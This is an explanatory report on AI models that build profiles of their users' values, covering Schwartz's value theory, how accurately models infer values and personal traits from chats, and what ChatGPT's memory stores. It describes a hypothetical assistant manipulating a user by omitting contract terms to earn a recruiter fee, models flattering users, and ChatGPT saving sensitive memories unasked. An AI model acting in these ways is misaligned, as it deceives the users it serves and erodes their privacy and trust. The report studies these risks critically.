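# Transparency and safeguards for AI systems that model their users' values

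## What value-aware AI systems are and why they need safeguards

A value-aware AI system forms a model of its user's values and uses that model, whether or not it acts in the user's interest. Publicly available assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot can work this way, because they can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next and fit their answers to it. The central record is a value profile, which describes in numbers or words how important different values are to one person.

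Suppose a woman chats with an assistant for a month, mostly about work and family. She complains about a manager who rewrites every draft, worries about the mortgage, and mentions that she drives to her mother's each Sunday and cooks for the religious holidays her mother still keeps. Then she asks whether to take a job abroad. The assistant answers that the job would give her the independence she lacks now but end her Sunday visits to her mother, and it suggests asking the employer to pay for regular flights home. This advice is more personal than a list of the usual pros and cons of emigrating because the assistant has inferred from their earlier chats that she values independence and tradition, though she never said so.

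Whether this is good advice depends partly on whether the assistant understands her correctly and on whose purposes the answer serves. She has no easy way to check either.

### Values, beliefs and preferences

A value is a lasting goal that guides a person's choices across situations, such as security or independence. A belief is something the person holds true, and a preference is what they pick when they have options. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) made the same distinctions in *AI and My Values*, a study of how 20 people judged a chatbot's attempts to infer their values from about a month of casual conversation. These terms are not quite settled, since Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory dominates research on values, describes values as beliefs inseparable from feeling. He means beliefs about which goals are worth pursuing, whereas beliefs in the narrower sense are about how the world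 is, for example that a job abroad pays better or that a contract is permanent.

Those narrower beliefs determine what a value leads a person to do. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) give the example of people who care about nature, who will be drawn to electric cars if they think the cars are cleaner than the alternatives and put off if they think the cars do more damage. They tested the idea on 1,724 people, using short descriptions of a choice that were worded neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against it. What participants believed about the choice determined whether holding the value made them like it more or less. So an assistant can be right that the woman prizes security and still misjudge what she will want, because security could push her towards the foreign salary or keep her near home. Ponizovskiy and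 colleagues also acknowledge that values have only modest effects on behaviour, since many other, more immediate influences affect what people do.

Inferring people's values from their choices is no safer. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the reasons. People choose on bad information, trade one value off against another, and limit their wishes to what their circumstances allow. If the woman stopped applying for promotion years ago because nobody in her office ever got one, a system that learned from her choices could record that achievement matters little to her and advise her accordingly.

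### Schwartz's theory and its questionnaire

To judge whether a profile is accurate, researchers need a list of values and a way to measure them. Most take both from Schwartz, who derives values from three requirements of human life: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive and doing well. Because everyone faces these requirements, he expects people in all cultures to recognise the same values but to rank them differently.

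The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours are compatible, in the sense that one action can serve both, as a trip somewhere new serves stimulation and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict, so that pursuing one usually means giving up some of the other. Two oppositions organise the whole: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence, which is concern for others. The woman's question falls across the first of these. As Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, points out, the circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and researchers may cut it into as many slices as they find useful. The original version had ten. The refined version has these 19:

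| Part of the circle | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought) | Freedom to form one's own ideas |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (action) | Freedom to decide what one does |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards |
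| Self-enhancement | Power (dominance) | Control over people |
| Self-enhancement | Power (resources) | Control over money and other resources |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Face | A good public image, no humiliation |
| Conservation | Security (personal) | Safety in one's own surroundings |
| Conservation | Security (societal) | A safe and stable society |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping family, cultural or religious customs |
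| Conservation | Conformity (rules) | Obeying laws and obligations |
| Conservation | Conformity (interpersonal) | Not upsetting or harming others |
| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility | Seeing how little one counts in the larger scheme |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (dependability) | Being someone one's own group can rely on |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring) | The welfare of people close to one |
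| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern) | Equality and justice for everyone |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (nature) | Protecting the environment |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (tolerance) | Accepting people unlike oneself |

The matching questionnaire is the PVQ-RR, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each value, and nine in ten people finish it in eight minutes or less. It never uses the word "values". Each item describes what matters to a person, such as having a good time, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). This indirect method suits people who have never put their values into words.

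Scoring takes two steps. Say the woman answers the three tradition items with 5, 5 and 4. Their average is 14 ÷ 3, or 4.67. Her average over all 57 items is 4.20, and subtracting it gives her centred score for tradition:

4.67 − 4.20 = +0.47

Subtracting the person's average corrects for differences in how people use rating scales. It also reflects Schwartz's view that behaviour follows from trade-offs between values. Someone who also scored 4.67 on tradition but averaged 5.20 overall would get −0.53, which would put tradition among the values she cares about less. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that the median group's average for tradition was −0.72. A score of +0.47 is therefore high, although they caution against reading their figures as norms.

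Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, question the second step. They argue that a person who rates nearly everything as important may live by her values more than others do, and that centring discards this information. Centring can also change results considerably. In a meta-analysis they discuss, valuing power correlates at −0.57 with an agreeable personality when researchers centre the scores and at −0.25 when they leave them raw. The relative score seems right for an assistant weighing one of the woman's goals against another, but it doesn't show how much she cares about any of them.

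The questionnaire also measures some values more reliably than others. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the three items for each value were acceptably consistent for 15 of the 19 values in the large majority of the 49 groups, but for humility in only 4 groups. If an AI system's estimate of someone's humility disagrees with their questionnaire score, the score may be wrong.

### The case for personalising to values

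An assistant that has no information about its user's values relies on defaults that somebody else chose. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) base much of their case on this in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. Developers train large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants, to fit human preferences. At the time, this training typically used feedback from fewer than a hundred people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers. The resulting models were then released to hundreds of millions of people. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system put Western and American customs first.

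There is some evidence that the people who build these systems do not share the priorities of those who use them. Yun and colleagues cite a survey in which AI practitioners put more weight on fairness, while the American public cared more about safety, privacy and performance. Li describes work with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose preferred rules for AI differed from those of the developers.

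Personalisation is one way to avoid choosing a single set of norms for everyone. The formal change is small. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far, and a personalised model makes that probability depend on the user as well. With personalisation, Kirk and colleagues expect advice to fit the person better and need less explaining, people with different moral outlooks to get answers that respect them, and users who can direct how the system treats them to feel that it belongs to them. Some participants in *AI and My Values* also used their profiles to reflect on themselves, noticing habits they wanted to change or tensions between what they said they wanted and what they kept talking about.

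The case is good for questions like the woman's, where the right answer differs from person to person, but weaker where other people have a stake. A hospital needs an assistant that follows medical ethics, whatever the nurse using it values, and Li argues that such settings call for norms that the affected parties work out together. Personalisation can also narrow what a person hears, because language models already tend to echo the opinions in a user's question, and a stored profile gives them more opinions to echo.

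### Knowing, expressing and serving

Discussions of value-aware systems often conflate three properties that a system can have separately: knowing what a user values, expressing those values, and serving the user's welfare.

Knowing a user's values means holding an accurate profile of them. Expressing those values means producing words or decisions that fit the profile, as when Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions about wealth and community in each participant's own voice. A system can imitate a user's voice without knowing her values, since a reply may match her tone exactly but get her opinion wrong. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, is distinct from both.

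Suppose the company behind the assistant in the job-abroad example earns a fee from the recruiter whenever someone accepts. The assistant tells the woman that she has always put her family's security first, and that this salary is how she can protect them. Its description of her is accurate, and the reply sounds like something she might say herself, but it leaves out that the contract runs for six months. The assistant has given her a false belief about which choice serves her values, without changing the values themselves. An accurate profile makes this kind of steering easier because the assistant can use it to choose which false belief to supply.

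Yun and colleagues call it "weaponized empathy", and they warn that a system "can perfectly mirror your values while still acting against your interests". Their study did not test this warning, since their chatbot had no hidden aim and they did not measure harm. The problem can also arise without anyone intending it. A system whose training rewards agreeable answers could tell the woman to go simply because she sounded fed up that week. Kirk and colleagues are more favourable to personalisation, but they do not promise that it produces results a user would endorse on reflection, especially when the system picks up its signals without asking the user.

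Yun and colleagues give two reasons why AI influence on people's values calls for safeguards that nobody demands against persuasive friends. The first is that human motives such as status, affection and money are familiar. The second is that people have evolved ways of sensing deceit, which fail when the influence comes as text on a screen. The second reason is weaker because it applies equally to a swindler's letter. The first holds up better. The reader of a letter can ask what its writer stands to gain, but a user cannot inspect the training data, fine-tuning and reward signals that produce an assistant's objectives. An assistant also has no reputation among the user's friends to lose.

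After the study, 14 of the 20 participants said they had not felt uneasy seeing an AI analyse their conversations, yet 17 were concerned about companies building value profiles. These answers are consistent, since the concern seems to be about who holds the profile and what they use it for. The proportions are weak evidence about the wider public, because the participants were few, mostly in their early twenties, and recruited through the researchers' own networks.

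### From inference to accountability

Two trends make it harder to ensure that a system that knows a user's values also serves that user. First, systems are becoming harder to understand, and neither users nor outside experts can readily tell what objectives produce an answer, even when the system prints its reasoning. Second, more people are using them. Kirk and colleagues wrote of hundreds of millions of users in 2024, and more than a billion people use AI now. People turn to assistants to draft an email to the boss, fight an insurance claim, or decide whether to leave a partner, so a single profile can affect a large part of someone's life.

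Safeguards can act at several points. In the woman's case, the assistant first infers that she values tradition, and it may be wrong. It stores the inference, perhaps as a note in its memory or in a form she cannot view, and uses it when she asks about the job, possibly months after the conversations it came from. The company may or may not tell her about any of this. If the assistant explains why it thinks tradition matters to her, the explanation may not give the real cause. She may be able to correct or delete the profile, but the change may not affect the assistant's answers. Finally, someone else has to hold the company to account if it breaks its promises, because she can see only her own side of the exchange.

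Yun and colleagues ask for systems that make the extraction of values "visible, bounded, and revocable" for other people as well as the user. One of their participants talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits, which gave the system material for profiles of two people who had never agreed to take part. The woman's mother is in the same position. The record includes her Sundays and religious holidays, and a settings page in her daughter's account gives her no say over it.

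## How an assistant infers a person's values, and how accurately

An assistant rarely asks its users what they value, so it has to infer their values from what they say about other things. Yun and colleagues tested how accurately an AI can do this. Their 20 participants chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then built a profile from each person's messages, and the participants judged the results in an interview of about two hours. They looked at what the AI had extracted from their chats, rated its attempts to answer questions in their voice, and read its explanations of the scores it gave them.

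Over the month, the average participant sent 159 messages in eight or nine sessions, only about 3.3 hours in all. Day was instructed to act like a good friend and bring up new topics, and these basic instructions didn't mention values. But before each session, Gemini read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy, and one version of Gemini's instructions for this covered the person's "core motivations, fears, values". Day therefore probably drew out more personal material than an assistant used for spreadsheets would, although some people have talked to their assistants for years rather than a month.

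### From messages to a profile

Software first cut each chat log into short overlapping stretches, and Gemini picked out the most relevant topics in each. From the messages of the woman considering a job abroad, it might pick out her manager's rewrites, the mortgage, and cooking for her mother's holidays. Because people mention the same topic in different words, another model converted each topic into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The software then merged topics whose embeddings were close enough.

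Gemini then filed each topic under one or more of six areas of life (people, lifestyle, education, work, culture and leisure) and scored how the person seemed to feel about it, from −7 to +7. It also wrote a short reason and linked each topic to the messages behind it, which participants could click through to see. Some of the topics they found were very specific, including cheap chicken recipes and a Taylor Swift obsession. The 20 chat histories yielded 2,207 topics, about 110 per person. The people category accounted for 23.4% of them and culture for only 6.3%.

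A map of topics shows only what someone talks about, so to build a value profile, Gemini went back to the conversation history and filled in the PVQ-RR as if it were the user. For each of the 57 items, it had to return a sentence in the user's voice, a rating from 1 to 6, a confidence level, and the messages that supported the rating. On the item about following the customs of one's family or religion, it might give the woman a 5 and cite her messages about her mother's holidays. These ratings produce 19 centred scores, as a human respondent's would.

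This procedure gives a rating that rests on ten conversations no more weight than one that rests on a passing remark. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, weigh the evidence instead. Their system reads the messages people exchange with one another, and they tried it on 79 chat logs that 18 participants exported from WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Slack. A language model rates each conversation on the ten values of Schwartz's original theory, from 1 to 5. It also estimates, from 0 to 100, how revealing the conversation is overall ("insightfulness") and how clearly it shows each value ("confidence"). Each rating then gets this weight:

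weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness ÷ 100) × confidence ÷ 100

Suppose a long conversation about the woman's mother gets a 5 for tradition, with an insightfulness of 90 and a confidence of 80, while a short exchange about a takeaway gets a 2, with 10 and 30. The weights are 0.736 and 0.084:

(0.736 × 5 + 0.084 × 2) ÷ (0.736 + 0.084) = 4.69

A plain average would be 3.5, so the takeaway now has little effect on the result. The method's weak point is that the model itself supplies the insightfulness and confidence figures, and it can be confident but wrong.

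### How close the predictions came

Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues had also filled in the questionnaire themselves, so their answers could be compared with the AI's. The AI's rating matched the person's exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. At the level of whole values, the rank correlation was about 0.58, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

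A program that picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random would match a person's answer exactly 16.7% of the time. If people used all six answers equally often, it would come within one point 44.4% of the time, since 16 of the 36 possible pairs of answers are no more than one point apart. (We calculated both figures ourselves.) The AI clearly did better than random guessing, but that is an easy standard to beat. If most people in a group call most values important, a program that answered 5 every time would also often be within a point, without reading any messages.

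Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce given how often each side uses each answer, and by penalising a miss by the square of its size, so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a three-point miss costs nine times as much as a one-point miss. The results for the 19 values, from best to worst, were these:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
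|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Conformity (interpersonal) | 30.2% | 57.1% | 0.37 |
| Stimulation | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Universalism (concern) | 27.0% | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Hedonism | 27.0% | 65.1% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction (action) | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Security (personal) | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
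| Universalism (nature) | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Benevolence (dependability) | 38.1% | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Power (dominance) | 23.8% | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| Universalism (tolerance) | 31.7% | 76.2% | 0.19 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Conformity (rules) | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Power (resources) | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security (societal) | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
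| Self-direction (thought) | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The average kappa is 0.25 (our calculation). Yun and colleagues use 0.41 as one mark of high alignment, and only humility and achievement reach it.

The last row shows why kappa is useful. On forming one's own ideas, three-quarters of the AI's ratings were within one point, but its kappa was practically zero. This is probably because nearly everyone in this group wanted to think for themselves and the model gave nearly everyone a high score. Its ratings fitted the group but didn't show who differed from it, which is the information an assistant needs to personalise its advice.

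Most of the other values near the bottom seldom come up in a friendly chat: keeping rules, having money, the safety of the country, one's public image, and tradition. For keeping rules, exact matches were rarer than random guessing would give. The order of the table is uncertain, however, because each row is based on only about 60 pairs of answers. Humility comes first here, although Schwartz and Cieciuch found it the hardest value to measure consistently across cultures.

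The AI's answers were also about as consistent with one another as the participants' own. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently someone answers related questions, had a median of 0.78 for the AI and 0.72 for the participants. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that wrongly judges someone to be ambitious will presumably make the same mistake on all three questions about achievement.

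### Where the inferences go wrong

Participants could read the AI's reasoning for every item, and their objections revealed several kinds of error. One participant, P6, had given 5 out of 6 to an item about wanting his country to be secure and stable. The AI gave him a 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about this, although the subject had never come up. After reading the explanation, P6 began to doubt his own answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

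Yun and colleagues call this a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking. They seem to be right, because the AI's reason was about the conversations and gave P6 no new information about himself. Someone in a stable country can value its stability highly and never have reason to mention it to a chatbot.

Part of the problem is that the AI had to rate every item from 1 to 6. Koo and colleagues let their model answer "No data" instead. In pilot tests without that option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed. The option is easy to add, but researchers don't always include it: the prompts in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) also require a number for every trait. A profile with "No data" answers would be less complete, and the gaps would tend to fall on the values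 at the bottom of the table.

The AI can sometimes correctly infer a value that the user has never discussed. Another participant, P3, had also given 5 to the item about a stable country and had never discussed national security. The AI gave him a 5 too, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it hadn't given him a 6, because he had talked about both his interest in the subject matter of war games and its horrors. Newer models than the two in this study may make such connections more often, but no model can infer a value that the user has given no hint of.

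The same habit of connecting things can produce nonsense. P1 had rated being wealthy 5 out of 6. The AI gave him a 2 and cited, among its evidence, a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. "It feels super forced," he said. The AI had trouble with wealth in general. Its answers to the three items on money had an alpha of −0.12, meaning they tended to contradict one another, while the participants' answers had an alpha of 0.60. Gemini appears to have treated being rich, having the power that money brings, and owning things that show wealth as separate matters, but people who care about one usually care about the others.

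In other cases the AI had good evidence but attached it to the wrong value. P10 had told Day that she lived "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". The AI took this as proof that she wanted above all to avoid being shamed by others, and gave her a 6 with 95% confidence. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The questionnaire item measures the value Schwartz calls face, which concerns public image, but her embarrassment was private. P12 objected to the same confusion in his own profile. P19 liked asking probing questions to get an interesting reaction. The AI interpreted this curiosity as a desire to control people and gave him a 5, where he had given himself a 2.

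P9's case is harder to settle. She had rated caring for nature at 5, the AI gave her a 2, and she admitted that she wasn't doing much for the environment. But the item is about what matters to her. As Ponizovskiy and colleagues stressed, values have only modest effects on behaviour, so her inaction is weak evidence against her rating.

Across the group, the AI overrated independence and underrated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from their training data. Consistent with that, when the AI had to guess about subjects one participant never discussed, it ranked technology and mathematics high and everything else low. The bias could also arise because participants said little about some values, since only 6.3% of the extracted topics concerned culture and the AI scored unmentioned values low. The study cannot separate the two causes. A "No data"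 option would correct for missing information, but it would not help if a model underrates tradition even in people who talk about it. Either way, an assistant with this bias would be more likely to tell the woman to take the job abroad, because it would give too much weight to her independence and too little to her mother's holidays.

### Whether self-report is a fair yardstick

All of these figures treat participants' own answers as the truth, but sometimes those answers were wrong. P2 realised that she had misread several questions. P5 thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she would answer more decisively a second time. P16 hesitated over the words "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. P6 suggested that people use surveys to make themselves feel better, and he felt that his chats had revealed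 a wish to be rich that he hadn't admitted on the form.

Some of these second thoughts came after participants read the AI's explanations, so they may be further cases of people deferring to it. The blind comparison is cleaner evidence because it came before participants saw any explanation of the scores. Each participant looked at two unlabelled charts, one from their own questionnaire and one from the AI's predictions, and picked the one that represented them better. Five of the 20 picked the AI's chart, whereas about ten would have done so if the charts had been equally good. Most participants were therefore better represented by their own answers, but fewer would have picked the AI's chart if the questionnaire were a perfect measure of their values.

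In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar difficulty with personality tests. Nobody can observe a person's true personality directly, so comparing an AI's assessment with a questionnaire only compares two imperfect measures. Asking people the same questions again two weeks later would at least show how consistent their answers are. If someone's answers shift by a point between sittings, an AI that is off by a point has done as well as the questionnaire.

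A deeper problem is that people show different values to different people. Koo and colleagues built a separate profile for each of their participants' relationships. Using those profiles, a simple classifier could identify which relationship an unseen conversation came from in 36.8% of cases, against 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said with whom they showed more of a given value, such as whether they showed more ambition with an adviser or with a friend. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system on the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found. Still, it suggests that much of the variation between relationships is real.

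A chatbot sees only one of these relationships. P7 said that if she kept talking to Day about her job, its impression of her would come from her job, which was only part of her life. The PVQ-RR asks people about themselves in general, so an AI's description of someone can match how they come across in chat and still differ from their questionnaire results. The general answer seems more useful for advice on a large decision. The woman may discuss only work with her assistant, even if her decision about the job depends on her role as a daughter.

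### Why so many participants were convinced

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 18 agreed that the map of topics was accurate. These responses seem hard to reconcile with an average kappa of 0.25. This is partly because the 13 were agreeing with a general statement about AI. A person can believe that AI can understand values and still find their own profile mediocre, and most participants did prefer their own chart.

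The embodiment test suggests another part. The AI answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone, one on wealth and one on whether community or individual freedom matters more. The other three were questions the participants had written themselves, such as ones they would use to size up a potential friend. Each question had four unlabelled answers, and participants rated how much each sounded like them, from 1 to 6:

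| What the AI worked from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Their 19 questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants could tell answers written to represent them from answers written to represent their opposites, so the AI had learned something accurate about them. But answers based on 19 scores did almost as well as answers based on a month of conversation. The chats mostly added voice and detail. P8 found an answer personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights, and P12 was struck that the AI had caught his tone. "Sounds like me" covers both an opinion and how it is expressed, so the ratings combine the two. Even answers based on random scores were rated near the middle of the scale, partly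 because they were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone.

A user's feeling that an assistant understands them is poor evidence that its profile of them is accurate. In a study of personality by Matšenas and colleagues, 33 participants had 20 short guided chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then took a standard 50-item questionnaire. Results from the chats and the questionnaire agreed only moderately, and average scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly. Participants nonetheless rated both sets of results equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5.

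The study by Yun and colleagues also had a small, young sample. Each participant accounts for five percentage points in any result, and many were starting a degree or a career or moving to another country. An older or more religious group might have been harder to convince, given how the AI handled tradition.

### Personality, politics and religion from ordinary text

There is more research on inferring traits that are easier to check than values, or that psychologists have measured for longer. According to Yun and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer sensitive personal details from harmless-looking text almost as well as people could, at a fraction of the cost. Newer studies examine conversations with chatbots rather than public posts.

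Researchers usually measure personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reported an average correlation of 0.29 between what two OpenAI models inferred from Facebook posts and how the users described themselves. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reported 0.44 with a chatbot designed to draw out users' personalities. In the guided chats of Matšenas and colleagues, correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These studies used different models and people, so the rise doesn't strictly measure progress, but it does suggest that an AI learns more when it can ask questions, which an assistant can do at any time.

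Even a correlation of 0.58 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 34% for 0.58 and 8% for 0.29.

*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, used more than 62,000 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, for Euronews, that the study's trained model predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy. That would be a clear success if the model chose among five categories, but only a little better than a coin toss if it chose between two.

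Language models can also infer political views. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model is small enough to run on a good laptop, so a company needs no special resources to attempt this.

The most thorough study of ordinary chat histories is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed every message that Llama 3.3 70B flagged as stating the person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had the same model guess three traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members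 it correctly identifies.

| Trait | The model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model got country or gender right, it usually needed no more than the first 5% of a person's messages. For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella also tested traits closer to values. The model scored 0.71 on religion and 0.52 on how people had voted in the 2024 general election. The religion score is less impressive than it looks because most Indians are Hindu, so a program could do well by always guessing Hindu. Chats predicted votes better than the same people's Google searches (0.46) or YouTube viewing (0.29), but YouTube searches predicted religion better than chats did (0.83).

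Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that its errors followed four stereotypes: it treated technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group.

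This resembles the tilt towards independence that Yun and colleagues found. When the chats don't settle a question, a model defaults to its learned assumptions, so its profiles are least accurate for people who don't fit them. Deleting revealing messages may not protect these people. In Zaman and Garimella's test, the filter removed what users had said about themselves, and the model used a stereotype instead.

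## What assistants store about users, and what users can see and delete

An inference about a user can affect a later conversation if the assistant stored either the inference or the messages behind it, since it can use those messages to make the inference again. Both are part of the assistant's memory, which is whatever it keeps about a user and reuses beyond one conversation. Visible memory is the part the user can read in the product's settings. It works as a safeguard only if it shows most of what the assistant has kept and if deleting something there also deletes it everywhere else.

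### Where the information sits

ChatGPT keeps information about its users in several forms because OpenAI has added new ones over time. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved entries, which are short notes that ChatGPT writes during a conversation. A note about the woman considering a job abroad might record that she visits her mother on Sundays. Users can see a list of these notes and delete any of them. But ChatGPT stores the notes separately from the conversations, so deleting one doesn't delete the other.

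Generated summaries came a year later. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through a user's past chats and writes an up-to-date description of them without being asked. After a trip, for instance, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense. A more capable version began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. Users can open and correct a memory summary, but it gives only an overview of what the process has written. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't show individually. ChatGPT may therefore still have information about the woman's mother that the summary doesn't show.

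ChatGPT can also search past chats, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail directly. Users can read their old chats in full and delete them, but they can't easily tell which of several hundred conversations will influence the next answer. This form of storage matters most for values, because no profile of the user's values needs to exist. When the woman asks about the job, ChatGPT can find the chats about her mother, infer that tradition matters to her, and use that inference without saving it.

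Finally, information can end up in a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it generates. OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user leaves a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" on. Nobody can read the weights to find out what they contain about a particular person. Removing that information is also difficult. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five assistants, quotes draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which warns that erasing someone's data may require retraining or deleting the model. A company could also adapt a set of weights to a single user. Outsiders can't rule this out because companies don't fully publish how their memory works, but the controls they offer apply to text.

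### What ChatGPT saves without being asked

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the memory entries ChatGPT had saved for real users. European law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and 80 regular ChatGPT users requested theirs and donated it. The files record each time ChatGPT called its memory tool, so the researchers could match every entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

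Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allowed it to do for useful details. The researchers identified requests by searching for key phrases. The phrases they list are in English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have had to miss hundreds to change the result much. In one example that Dash and colleagues reproduce, a user writes "I prefer work life balance" and ChatGPT saves this passing remark as a lasting record of something close to a value.

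About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, most often names and details of people's economic or social situation. About 7% contained data from the law's most sensitive categories, such as health or religion, and just over half of the users had at least one such entry. OpenAI said at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. But about 144 of the 2,050 entries were sensitive, and users made only 84 requests to save anything, so ChatGPT probably saved many of the sensitive entries unasked. GPT-4o labelled the entries, so these percentages are approximate. On a sample of 100 entries, two of the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

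Psychological content was more common. GPT-4o found a reference to someone's state of mind in 52% of the entries, and here it agreed with the researchers 93% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these entries concerned desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals. Emotions appeared in only 14%. ChatGPT thus mostly saved what people want over a longer period rather than how they felt that day, and these longer-term wants are the most useful material for a value profile. But desires range from a taste in food to a wish to change one's life, so these figures don't show that half of all entries reveal someone's values.

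Dash and colleagues also found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written itself. They describe this as 84% of memories being grounded in what users had said. The overlap was 47% when they compared a memory with only the message that triggered it. In a more informative test, which compared meaning, GPT-4o judged that 77% of memories stated or paraphrased something in the history, 14% followed from it logically, 5% had weak support, and 4% had none. Some of the memories with no support may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Memories can also be inferences, as when ChatGPT recorded that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana".

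The 65 users had about 32 entries each, so roughly three of a typical user's entries had little or no support. The entries were much more reliable than the value predictions in the study by Yun and colleagues, but the task was also much easier. Writing down that someone visits her mother on Sundays takes less judgement than deciding how much she values tradition. The woman could find every one of her saved entries correct and still not learn what ChatGPT concludes from them together.

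### Rewording a question before sending it

Since users have so little say in what ChatGPT saves, Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that works on a question before ChatGPT saves anything from it. It uses a language model to predict what ChatGPT would save, warns the user about anything sensitive, and suggests a rewording that asks for the same information without tying it to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

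The researchers built the predictor from three openly available models, which they either trained on data from five users or showed ten examples. Predicting a memory takes less than half a second, and the models are small enough for a university to run on its own servers. Running them locally matters because a shield that sent the original question to another company would expose it to that company instead.

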